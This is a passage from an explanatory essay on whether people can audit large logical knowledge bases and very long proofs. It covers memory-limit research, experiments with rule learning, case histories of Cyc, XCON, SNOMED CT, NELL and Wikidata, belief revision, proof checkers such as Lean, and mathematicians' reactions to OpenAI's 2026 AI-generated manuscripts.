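Each statement looks reasonable, but together they imply that there are no patients. Suppose Mrs Lund is a patient. She is not a drug, so she has no recorded interactions. In logic, a claim about all members of an empty set is true, so all her recorded interactions are mild. By the first statement she is a low-risk drug, and by the second she is a drug, which contradicts the fourth.

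Most readers will miss this unless they know that "all" works this way in logic. The first statement should have required at least one recorded interaction. Horridge and colleagues proposed scoring a justification's difficulty by the kinds of statement and inference in it, and tested the scores on OWL users. Counting the statements would not measure the difficulty here, since the ibuprofen verdict has a larger support set and is much easier to follow.

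### How much a person can consider at once

Research on memory helps explain why some short explanations are hard to follow. Narayanan and colleagues cite George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold about seven items in mind. Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) argues that the limit is only about four when people cannot rehearse or group the items. A familiar group, or chunk, can count as one item, so someone who recognises the names of American agencies can hold the letters CIAFBINSA as three items instead of nine.

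Despite this limit, a reader can check a rule with ten conditions joined by "and", because they can tick off each condition on the page without having to remember the rest. Checking is harder when the effect of one condition depends on the others. For example, age might increase the danger of warfarin by an amount that depends on kidney function, and kidney function might matter more at some doses than at others.

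In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Halford and colleagues asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on the others, so they had to consider the variables together. People became slower and less accurate when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that four interacting variables are about the most a person can process together.

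The number of premises in a step is therefore at best a rough guide to how hard it is for an auditor to follow. Checking twenty independent conditions takes patience, but following five that interact may be beyond most people unless they can break the step down or treat several conditions as one familiar concept.

### Rules that people can use

Writing knowledge in logic does sometimes help people understand it. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a demanding standard for programs that learn from examples. He called a program an ultra-strong learner if people who study what it has learned perform better than people who study only the examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning.

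Muggleton and colleagues showed examples of reactions from an invented chemistry to 22 students with a good background in logic and logic programming. The hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent", but only one student worked it out. On a seven-question test, the other 21 averaged 1.8 correct answers. After they read four rules that a learning program had derived from the examples, their average rose to 5.2. Another 21 students who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.3. The students could apply a rule that almost none of them could discover, even though the names in it meant nothing to them.

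Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to teach members of the public a more general skill. The task was to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible, which means starting with a test that rules out about half the possible faults. A learning program expressed this strategy in logic, and language models turned the logic into plain English. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 62 read these explanations, 42 read short ones written by experts, and 40 had no explanation. The groups did not differ significantly on circuits or on two related problems, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list.

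On the circuit problems, the 56 participants who had done well on their first question benefited from the experts' explanations but not from the language models' longer ones. Ai and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and the groups were so small that the result needs repeating. Still, a panel of three language models had rated explanations generated in this way above the hand-written templates that had taught people in earlier studies. Two of the three models had also written explanations for the study. Newer models may write better explanations than those of early 2025, but a high rating from a language model is weak evidence that a person will understand an explanation.

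*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai and Langer, 2022) mentions an earlier study in which explanations helped some people learning a game and hindered others. According to Ai and colleagues, explanations become counterproductive when understanding them takes more effort than solving the problem without them.

### What the names contribute

In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that programmers mislead themselves by giving parts of a program suggestive names. A programmer who calls a procedure "UNDERSTAND" may come to believe that it understands something. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still convinced that it understood anything.

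The same test works on a rule from the drug program. Here is the bleeding rule with its original names and then with arbitrary codes:

- If *takes*(patient, drug) and *anticoagulant*(drug), then *raised bleeding risk*(patient).
- If *R7*(*x*, *y*) and *G31*(*y*), then *G58*(*x*).

If programmers replace "anticoagulant" with "G31" throughout the store, the program will reach the same conclusions as before. The word "anticoagulant" makes a reader think of blood, clotting and injury, but the program has only the facts and rules that mention the term. If none of them connects it with clotting, the program has no information about clotting, whichever name is used.

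A name can also hide an error. Suppose the programmers used *takes* to mean "has ever had a prescription for". The rule would still apply to Mrs Lund after she stopped taking warfarin, but a nurse would probably read *takes* as meaning current use. Siu and colleagues describe research by Rick Vinter and colleagues in which trained computer scientists made a related mistake. When a formal specification referred to real things, they tended to reason informally about those things instead of following the logic. The same caution applies to the labels researchers give to features in neural networks.

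However, codes alone would make an audit harder. In another experiment from 2018, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students short logic programs about family relationships. Students found programs that used the familiar names "father" and "mother" easier than programs that used codes. Students who could say what relationship a program defined also answered more questions about it correctly. For the program that defined "ancestor", students who named the relationship correctly averaged 5.8 out of 7, compared with 3.1 for those who gave a wrong name.

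An auditor needs both the version with codes and the version with names. The codes are enough to check that a conclusion follows from its premises, and they prevent the reader from filling gaps with general knowledge. To check that the premises are true, the auditor needs the names and a definition of what each one covers.

### Understanding a large system in parts

Defenders of formal representations can reply that nobody needs to understand a large system all at once. Engineers divide it into modules, and a good interface shows the reader one module at a time. Checking every pair among the 100,000 rules in Muehlhauser's example would take more than 40,000 person-years. Dividing the rules into 1,000 modules of 100 could reduce that to about 45 person-years at the same rate, because it would leave only about 5 million pairs of rules within modules and about 500,000 pairs of modules to check.

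The saving depends on whether a reader who understands the parts separately can work out what they do together. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, propose conditions under which this should be possible for equations. They start from the assumption that people often understand a complicated expression by breaking it down, and they give two rules for building expressions that remain understandable:

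- A person who understands an expression can also understand the result of applying a function of one variable to it, because the function can be drawn as a curve.
- A person who understands two expressions can also understand their sum, difference, product or ratio, provided the two have no variables in common.

Their example predicts the temperature *t* of water that starts as ice. It uses the mass *m*, the heat supplied *E* and the starting temperature *t*₀:

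*t* = *s*₁(*E*/*m* + *s*₂(*t*₀)).

The computer learns the two curves, *s*₁ and *s*₂, from data. The curve *s*₁ rises to 0 °C, stays level while the ice melts, rises to 100 °C, stays level while the water boils, then rises again. The curve *s*₂ is nearly a straight line. A reader can study each curve separately and then follow how they combine. This equation accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the data. A standard program that searches for ordinary equations reached 86.7% with a formula of up to 40 terms.

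The condition about shared variables is important. If *x* is between 0 and 1, then *x* and 1 − *x* each range from 0 to 1, but their sum is always 1 because both depend on the same *x*. Someone who studied them separately might expect the sum to range from 0 to 2. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar report that 86 of 100 equations in a physics collection can be written in a form that meets their conditions.

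A medical knowledge base would probably meet them less often. Mrs Lund's age could affect her risk of bleeding, her kidney function and the right dose of several drugs, so the modules for these topics would share a fact. An auditor could approve each module and still miss what happens when all three respond to the same change in age. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar also accept that some curves are hard to interpret and that combining many may demand a lot of the reader.

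The human experiments give the modular approach mixed support. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) suggests that defining a new unit and explaining the rest in terms of it can limit how much a person must process at once. Yet named concepts slowed people down in the alien experiments. In the family experiment, adding a concept for "parent" cut the definition of "great-grandparent" from eight rules to three. The added concept appeared to help only when the program used codes and the students had not yet tried to name the relationship, and even then the evidence was marginal.

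These experiments may underestimate the value of modules. Each question concerned a different alien, so participants had to learn new rules every time and had little chance to benefit from learning a concept. A pharmacist, by contrast, learns what "raised risk of bleeding" means once and uses it for years, until it becomes a single chunk.

The evidence on interfaces is also mixed. In pilot tests, Lage and colleagues found that colour-coding helped people find the relevant parts of a rule. In the capture-the-flag experiment, however, translating formulas into English did not measurably improve accuracy. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people examples of plans alongside the specification, or asking them to choose the valid specification from several. Either change might make people less inclined to approve whatever they see, but would not show whether the modular approach works for 100,000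 rules. The largest rule sets in these experiments had about a dozen lines.

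## What happened when people audited and corrected very large knowledge bases?

Experiments with a dozen rules cannot show whether people can audit millions of them, but some organisations have had to try. The boldest claim of success concerns Cyc, a common-sense knowledge base that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984 and his company, Cycorp, developed. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argue that people can trust and interpret even Cyc's long arguments, because Cyc records every step and the source of every fact and rule. Lenat had spent four decades on the project, so the claim needs outside evidence.

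### What Cycorp says about Cyc

Lenat and Marcus say that Cyc contains tens of millions of assertions, written by hand over about 2,000 person-years. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* reports more than 25 million rules and assertions about some 1.5 million concepts. At a minute each, reading 25 million assertions would take 208 person-years. Writing them took less than ten minutes each on average, even if none of the 2,000 person-years was spent on software.

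Most of Cyc's assertions are general rules, and a good rule can replace many facts. Stating separately that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair among 10,000 common kinds of living thing, would take something like 100 million statements. Cyc instead has one rule, which says that two biological groups have no members in common unless one group contains the other. An auditor can read that rule in seconds, but a mistake in it could affect conclusions about every species.

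Cyc also divides its knowledge into about 10,000 named contexts, or microtheories. For example, Jedi exist in the Star Wars context but not in the real-world one. Cycorp requires the statements within a context to agree but lets different contexts disagree, so Cyc can hold the conflicting opinions of two experts. Each context has assumptions that apply to everything in it. "Fluorine is a gas", for example, belongs to a context that assumes ordinary temperatures and pressures. An auditor therefore has to check the assumptions as well as the statement.

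According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc's staff check each assertion by hand before entering it, and software alerts them if it seems to contradict anything already in the knowledge base. They often resolve the conflict by assigning the two statements to different contexts, such as different years. This is sensible when each statement is true in its own context, but if one is false, separating them removes the warning and leaves the error.

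The number of steps in a Cyc argument depends partly on which reasoner produced it. Cyc has more than 1,100 reasoners, each specialised for a particular kind of problem. One of them stores the results of chains such as "Austin is in Texas, Texas is in the United States" in advance, so Cyc can look up in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Cycorp turned off its general theorem prover about ten years before the 2023 paper, after it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. An auditor has to trust the specialised reasoners or check their work separately.

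Cycorp describes arguments of up to 1,000 steps. Software translates them into English, selects a few key steps and lets the user ask for more detail about any of them. This makes a long argument manageable, but the user has to rely on the software to select the steps that matter.

Longer arguments in Cyc also deserve less trust, because nearly all of its knowledge is true only by default. If each of a hundred steps holds 99% of the time and the exceptions are independent, all hundred hold only about 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that a long chain of usually true steps can lead to an error. Cyc partly compensates by searching for arguments on both sides and preferring the more specific ones. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc concludes that Fred from Vitoria probably speaks Basque. The auditor must then check several arguments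 and the rule for choosing between them.

A long argument can also be easier to test than a bare answer. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, Cyc looked for causal chains that might explain statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases. One chain led from a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps, and an intermediate step predicted that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D. Researchers could check such predictions against patient records without accepting the rest of the argument.

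### What outsiders found

The most informative outside test of Cyc's explanations took place in the early 2000s. Paul Allen's company Vulcan gave three teams, including one from Cycorp, four months to encode 70 pages of introductory college chemistry. Engineers then translated 100 new questions into each system's formal language, and three chemistry professors gave separate marks for the systems' answers and explanations.

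Cyc answered slightly more than half of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The professors rarely found a mistake in its explanations, but found them harder to understand than those of the other two systems. Some ran to more than 16 pages and buried the chemistry an auditor would need among trivial steps.

The test is old, and Cycorp later improved how it filtered explanations. The test used only about 15,000 of Cyc's concepts, roughly one per cent of the current number, so the size of the full knowledge base can't have caused the problem. Calculations that chemists do without thinking took up many lines in Cyc's explanations.

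In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu concludes that there is still no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc and criticises Cycorp's secrecy and insularity. The lack of evidence does not refute Lenat and Marcus, because a system can be easy to audit without being generally intelligent. But the secrecy makes their claim hard to test, because outsiders cannot sample the assertions and count the errors, and Lenat and Marcus give no error rate.

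### XCON and its changing rules

More is known about the upkeep of XCON, an expert system with about one rule for every 4,000 assertions in Cyc. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, let customers choose from a wide range of components. Some orders combined incompatible parts, and others left out something essential. Technical editors corrected the orders by hand until XCON, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, took over much of the work.

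Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes the handover from inside Digital. The company received XCON in 1980 with about 750 rules and soon found that the system needed ongoing maintenance. The engineers assigned to maintain it were not AI specialists, and none of them knew the language the rules were written in. They needed about a year and a great deal of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could manage alone. Digital later trained new maintainers with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

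By 1987, XCON had 6,200 rules. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of them changed every year, which is about 3,100 rules, or a dozen every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but changing it was becoming harder. Every new product brought new components to describe, so many of the changes were not corrections.

Customers' orders constantly tested XCON. According to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university lecture page, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98%. If those figures are right, it got between 1,600 and 4,000 orders wrong. Somebody had to assemble each computer, so there was a good chance they would notice a missing cable. An error in a rule that no order had yet triggered could remain hidden.

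Possible interactions between rules were a bigger difficulty than reading them. At a minute per rule, one person could read all 6,200 in less than three weeks. But between 1980 and 1987, while the number of rules grew about eightfold, the number of pairs that might interact grew nearly seventyfold, from about 281,000 to 19.2 million.

Yen, Juang and MacGregor, who worked outside Digital, call XCON's maintenance a nightmare in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability* (1991). They cite earlier work that attributed the difficulty to a lack of clear information about what each rule was for. They also criticise the hidden criteria that rule-based systems use to choose between rules when several apply at once. If a system always runs the most specific rule that applies, for example, adding a new rule can stop an old, unedited one from running.

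Yen and colleagues' solution separates the purpose of a rule from the details of carrying it out. In one example, a rule displays a car's status whenever the driver's door is open. Separate methods check the tyre pressure and the brake fluid, and the programmer states whether the system should run all the methods that apply or only the most specific. A maintainer can then add a check without guessing how it will affect the others. Yen and colleagues demonstrated this with simple examples but did not rebuild XCON. Digital had already begun writing a successor in a new language, RIME, designed to make maintenance easier.

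### Absurd conclusions in SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT is a medical terminology that many countries use in electronic health records. It contains more than 300,000 concepts, many of them defined in logic, and a reasoner uses these definitions to arrange the concepts in a hierarchy. A hospital can then search for a broad category, such as heart disease, and find patients whose records mention only a specific diagnosis.

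In *Getting the Foot out of the Pelvis* (2011), Rector, Brandt and Schneider audited parts of the hierarchy, starting with diagnoses that clinicians commonly record and examining where the reasoner had placed them. The hierarchy treated some foot problems as problems of the pelvis. They attributed such errors largely to modelling patterns repeated across many definitions. Because they looked for patterns in common diagnoses, their audit does not give an error rate for the whole terminology.

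In *Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+* (2007), Baader, Peñaloza and Suntisrivaraporn describe a similar error. SNOMED CT classified the amputation of a finger as a kind of amputation of the arm. It uses the term "arm structure" for the whole arm or any part of it, including a finger. This works well for infections, because an infected finger is an infection somewhere in the arm. But if arm amputation is defined as removing an arm structure, the definition also covers amputating a finger.

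A consistency check would not catch the mistake, because no statement in the terminology ruled out the conclusion. A person had to recognise that the conclusion was absurd. Software could then use methods like those described earlier for ontologies to find the few responsible definitions among more than 300,000.

Choosing the right correction matters as much as finding the definitions. Removing the statement that a finger is an arm structure would fix the amputation error but also lose the correct conclusion about infections. A better correction would define arm amputation as the removal of the entire arm. Editors would then have to look for other operations with the same problem and check every search or medical rule that relied on the old categories.

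### Errors that spread in NELL

The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, began reading web pages in January 2010. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon gave it categories, such as cities and baked goods, with a few examples of each. NELL looked for phrases that often appeared around the examples, used those phrases to find new members of each category, and used the new members to find more phrases.

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) reports NELL's early results. In 67 days, NELL added 242,453 beliefs. The researchers estimated from samples that 74% were correct, which would mean about 63,000 were false. Accuracy fell from about 90% for beliefs added in the first third of the run to 57% for those added in the last third.

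One cause was that NELL used its mistaken beliefs to learn new ones. In October 2010, Steve Lohr of the *New York Times* reported that NELL had classified "Internet cookies" as baked goods. It had read "I deleted my Internet cookies", so when it read "I deleted my files", it inferred that files were probably baked goods too. Tom Mitchell, who led the project, noticed the problem while looking through the category, corrected the entry on cookies and restarted NELL's learning about baked goods. Deleting only "files" would have left the faulty pattern in place to produce more errors.

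NELL ran without help for its first six months. The researchers then began to spend about five minutes every two weeks on each category and relation, correcting obvious mistakes. This was far too little time to read every belief, but an early correction could prevent many later errors. Such quick checks work best for obvious mistakes, such as files listed as cakes. A wrong birth date for a minor politician would be easy to miss.

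### How Wikidata's editors share the work

Thousands of volunteers share the work of checking Wikidata, mostly looking after subjects they know. Each change goes into a public history, so other editors can see who made it and reverse it. Software also lists statements that break constraints, including the roughly six million type violations mentioned earlier. Editors can still save a statement that breaks a constraint, because the constraint may be wrong or the case may be an exception.

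In *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases* (2015), Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues searched Wikidata's history for deliberate damage. They found more than 100,000 cases among 24 million manual edits, or about 0.4%. They identified vandalism largely from edits that other people had reversed, so the count excludes vandalism that nobody noticed. It also excludes honest mistakes and errors that bots imported from other databases.

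Dividing the work among volunteers makes checking easier but does not make it complete. The 13,500 person-years of checking mentioned earlier would still take 25,000 people more than half a year each. Volunteers also do not share the work equally, and the entry for an obscure village is likely to receive much less attention than the entry for a head of state.

Most corrections in Wikidata are simple, because most statements there are not used to derive others. Changing a person's birthplace may alter a Wikipedia page that displays it, but it doesn't change the person's listed occupation. Changes to the hierarchy of classes have wider effects. If an editor mistakenly made "painkiller" a subclass of "antibiotic", a search for antibiotics that follows the hierarchy would also return every painkiller, including ibuprofen. A single edit would correct the error in Wikidata, but not in copies that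 people had already downloaded.

Editors can also mark a statement as deprecated instead of deleting it. This is useful when a reputable source contains a known error, because a bot might add a deleted statement back the next time it imports data from that source.

### Choosing which premise to give up

In a store that draws conclusions, nobody can remove a false conclusion without also giving up something that implies it. Logicians study this problem under the name belief revision. Three facts from the drug program are enough to show it:

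1. Mrs Lund takes warfarin.
2. Warfarin is an anticoagulant.
3. If Mrs Lund takes warfarin and warfarin is an anticoagulant, then she has a raised risk of bleeding.

Suppose a specialist examines Mrs Lund and finds that her risk is normal. An editor can remove the conflicting conclusion by deleting any one of the three facts. Her prescription may have ended, someone may have entered the wrong drug class, or the rule may be too simple because it ignores her dose. The three facts and the specialist's finding cannot all be true, but logic alone cannot determine which is false. If the specialist made a mistake, the editor should keep all three facts.

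Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proposed conditions for a rational choice in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). Their AGM postulates, named after their initials, treat a store as containing everything that follows from it. There are six basic postulates for removing a conclusion:

- **Closure:** the new store still contains everything that follows from it.
- **Success:** the conclusion is gone, unless it is a truth of logic.
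- **Inclusion:** the removal adds nothing new.
- **Vacuity:** if the store did not contain the conclusion, nothing changes.
- **Extensionality:** removing either of two logically equivalent conclusions has the same result.
- **Recovery:** putting the conclusion back restores everything lost in removing it.

Two more postulates apply when an editor removes a statement of the form "A and B" and keep the editor's choices for different conclusions consistent with each other.

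An editor can satisfy all of these postulates by giving up any one of the three facts, and a cautious editor may even suspend all three. To get a definite answer, the editor needs a ranking of which beliefs to keep longest, which logicians call an ordering of epistemic entrenchment. A hospital might rank textbook pharmacology above a patient's medication list because the list goes out of date more often. The ranking reflects the hospital's experience, and another hospital could reasonably choose a different one.

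Suppose the editor gives up the belief that Mrs Lund takes warfarin, and a later test shows that she has a raised risk after all. Recovery then requires the editor to believe again that she takes warfarin, although her risk might now have another cause, such as kidney disease. Many logicians reject the recovery postulate for this reason. Simply deleting the warfarin entry violates recovery but seems more sensible.

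The three choices also differ in how much else they change. In the actual program, the third fact comes from a general rule about all patients and all anticoagulants. Suppose 20,000 patients take an anticoagulant and 8,000 of them take warfarin. Reclassifying warfarin could remove warnings for 8,000 patients, and deleting the general rule could remove them for all 20,000. Removing Mrs Lund's entry changes only her record, but if she does take warfarin, that record would then be false and could hide a different interaction later. The best correction might be to add a low-dose exception to the general rule, but that requires medical knowledge that the store does not contain.

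Records of past reasoning can narrow the search for an error. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) describes a system that extends truth maintenance with knowledge about how errors spread in a particular field. When a conclusion turns out to be wrong, the system uses its record of the premises and a list of common types of error to identify a small set of suspects. It can then ask a specialist to decide which of them is wrong, instead of asking about the whole store.

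### Size, structure and labour

Size alone explains fewer of these failures than one might expect. A person could read all of XCON in three weeks, yet it became very hard to change. Changing it got harder as the number of rules grew, largely because the rules could affect each other in ways nobody had written down. Cyc is far larger, and its contexts are meant to prevent such interference. The contexts may work well, but without published error counts, nobody outside the company can compare the two systems.

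SNOMED CT's errors came mainly from its structure. A terminology with only a few dozen body parts would still classify the loss of a finger as the loss of an arm if it used the same definitions. Size made the mistake harder to notice and repeated it across more concepts. Bench-Capon, Coenen and colleagues say in *Two Aspects of the Validation and Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems* that such problems often arise because developers analyse a subject too superficially before they start writing, so the knowledge base does not reflect how the subject is organised. More proofreaders would find more of the errors, but the same design would keep producing them.

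NELL also had a structural weakness, because it treated its own guesses as evidence. The researchers could limit the damage by spending a few minutes on each category, although they might have prevented more of it by starting earlier. Wikidata's problem comes closest to being purely one of size. Most of its errors can be corrected one at a time, but it has far more statements than its editors can check.

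Hiring more people does not always solve a shortage of labour. Digital needed maintainers who understood both the rules and the computers, and training them took most of a year. Lenat and Marcus report that when Cycorp experimented with larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and there were more layers of management. Wikidata can use thousands of editors because one person can correct a birthplace without consulting the person correcting an occupation, whereas two people editing rules about bleeding risk would have to talk to each other.

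## Can a chain too long for anyone to read be checked by a machine?

A computer can check that a conclusion follows from rules somebody has already written, because this takes no judgement. A small program called a proof checker goes through a proof line by line and confirms that each line is either a stated premise or follows from earlier lines by one of a short list of permitted rules. People have to use judgement and talk to each other to change the rules about bleeding risk.

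For the ibuprofen verdict, the checker would take the bleeding rule, put "Mrs Lund" in place of "a patient" and "warfarin" in place of "a drug", and compare the result with the facts the step cites. If they match, it accepts the step. The checker contains no medical knowledge and does no searching. A chain of two billion steps would take it about a billion times as long as a chain of two, but each step would be no harder to check.

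An auditor can therefore rely on a small checking program, however long the proof is. The program that finds the proof may be huge, full of bugs, or a language model that nobody understands. If it makes a mistake, the checker rejects the faulty line. The auditor still has to trust the checker, the computer it runs on and the permitted rules, but these stay the same from one proof to the next, so people can examine them thoroughly once. They can also write a second checker and run the proof through both. A false proof would then pass only if both checkers had faults that allowed it.

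Lean, a language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs, checks proofs with a core program only thousands of lines long. An author who has not yet proved a claim can type "sorry" in place of the proof, and Lean accepts the claim for the time being. An auditor therefore looks for any remaining "sorry" and for unusual axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. When OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the accompanying Lean proofs contained no "sorry".

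### Two long computer proofs

According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof in 1976. They supposed that some map needed more than four colours and argued by hand that the smallest such map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then worked for more than a thousand hours to show that none of these arrangements could occur in it, because each would lead to an even smaller map that needed more than four colours.

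Mathematicians had to trust both the computer programs and hundreds of pages of cases worked out by hand. Ulrich Schmidt, who checked about 40% of the work done by hand for a thesis in 1981, found a significant error, which Appel and Haken repaired. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in Coq, a system similar to Lean, based on a later, simpler version of the argument. Coq checked the whole proof, including the part previously done by hand.

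A much longer proof settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if *a*² + *b*² = *c*², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The problem asks whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825.

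The possible half is easy to check, because a computer can test a colouring in a second. The impossible half covers 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings, a number with 2,356 digits. The researchers dealt with it as follows:

1. **Encode.** A short program gave each number a yes-or-no variable, where "yes" meant red. For each triple it wrote two conditions, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue. This produced 18,944 conditions.
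2. **Simplify.** If a number appears in only one triple, its colour can always be chosen to suit that triple, so the program dropped the triple. It also fixed the colour of 2,520, since swapping red and blue throughout turns any solution into another solution.
3. **Split.** The program divided the problem into a million cases, each of which fixed the colours of between 12 and 49 numbers.
4. **Solve.** A cluster with 800 processor cores took about two days to show that every case was impossible, and recorded a proof of each.
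5. **Check.** A separate checker went through the proofs in about 16,000 processor hours. The researchers also had to check that the million cases left nothing out.

Most lines of the proof add a new condition. To check one, the checker assumes the opposite and follows the consequences. For example, if 3 and 4 are both red, 5 has to be blue, which may force the colour of another number. If a number is forced to be both red and blue, the new condition must hold. A few lines, such as the one that fixes the colour of 2,520, do not follow from the earlier conditions. For these, the checker confirms only that the new line cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable.

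The complete proof filled almost 200 terabytes. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about a million years to read that much text. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte list of the cases instead of the full proof, so anyone with enough computing power can regenerate the proof and check it again.

Their checker was an ordinary program and could have had a bug. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, using a program that had itself been formally verified. Confirming that all million cases were impossible took 2,608 days of processor time. The paper states one condition, that the original translation of the problem into yes-or-no variables was correct. A person can check the translation because the program that did it has only 19 lines of code.

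### Does an unread proof give anyone knowledge?

Appel and Haken's work led philosophers to dispute whether anyone knew that the four-colour theorem was true. Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians can normally survey a proof, that is, go through the whole of it and see that it works. Nobody could do this for the proof of the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians relied on evidence that such machines and programs were reliable when they accepted that the computer had filled in the missing steps. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rested partly on empirical evidence, as a laboratory result does, and that accepting it changed what counts as a proof.

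Tymoczko compared the computer to an imaginary Martian mathematician called Simon. Simon proves many results that others can confirm, then starts announcing results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. His colleagues trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko saw little difference in principle between this and an appeal to a computer.

Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On his view, computers gave mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing the idea of proof. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in the same year that mathematicians had always relied on calculations they took to be correct. If relying on such calculations makes a result empirical, much of older mathematics is empirical too.

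Tyler Burge went further in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), arguing that someone who learns a theorem from a computer can know it a priori, meaning that the justification does not depend on observation. He began with memory. A mathematician on page 40 of a proof relies on remembering page 3. Memory keeps the earlier result available, but "my memory is reliable" is not one of the proof's premises. Burge thought that other people, and in suitable cases computers, could pass on a result in much the same way. A person needs eyesight to read the message, but eyesight does not justify believing it. On this view, people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source tells them unless they have reason to doubt it.

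An auditor often does have reason to doubt. The company selling a drug program wants the hospital to trust it, and such software has failed before. Burge's principle could also cover a reliable machine's answer given without a proof, so it gives the hospital no particular reason to ask for one. The better argument for a proof is practical. Anyone who doubts the triples result can write a checker and run it, whereas Simon's colleagues had only his word. Tymoczko still seems right that some of the confidence in such a result comes from experience with machines, but Schmidt's discovery suggests that careful human reading isn't a safer basis.

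### Knowing that a result holds without understanding why

A reliable check tells a mathematician that a theorem is true, but may not help anyone see why. Heule and colleagues call proofs like theirs, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information". They did find a partial explanation for why the colouring fails at 7,825. Once someone colours 2,520 red, every successful colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 makes 5,180 and 5,865 red and makes 625 and 7,800 blue. But

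5,180² + 5,865² = 625² + 7,800² = 7,825².

If 7,825 were red, it would form a red triple with the red pair, and if it were blue, it would form a blue triple with the blue pair, so neither colour works.

A reader can follow this in a minute and check the sums with a calculator. But only a large computation supports its premise about "every successful colouring". Heule and colleagues did not know whether a proof exists that people could read from start to finish.

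Understanding matters to an auditor because it helps with questions that the proof doesn't settle. The triples proof covers red and blue, and shows little about what would happen with a third colour. A machine-checked proof that one dose of warfarin is safe might likewise not show how close that dose is to a dangerous one. The hospital could ask for another proof for each new dose, but it would have to know which doses to ask about.

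### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that tested this distinction, grouped into 372 families of related results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

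Lean had checked about 42% of the main results, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some of those without a Lean proof might contain errors. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that the mistake invalidated the main argument of one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). Readers easily miss sign errors, but a proof checker would normally reject a step that contained one.

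The same essay argues that the model's own checking must have been fairly good, because mathematicians had found few mistakes, though many would have loved to find one. This is some evidence, but its strength depends on how much they had read. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expected some errors, possibly serious.

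Several experts could not follow the manuscripts that interested them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the manuscripts he looked at, which he thought cited other people's work better.

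Mathematicians could still recognise an important result before they understood its proof. One manuscript claimed a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human who had done this would deserve an instant Fields Medal, as Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*. He could judge what the theorem would mean if true, because its statement is short and uses ideas he knows well.

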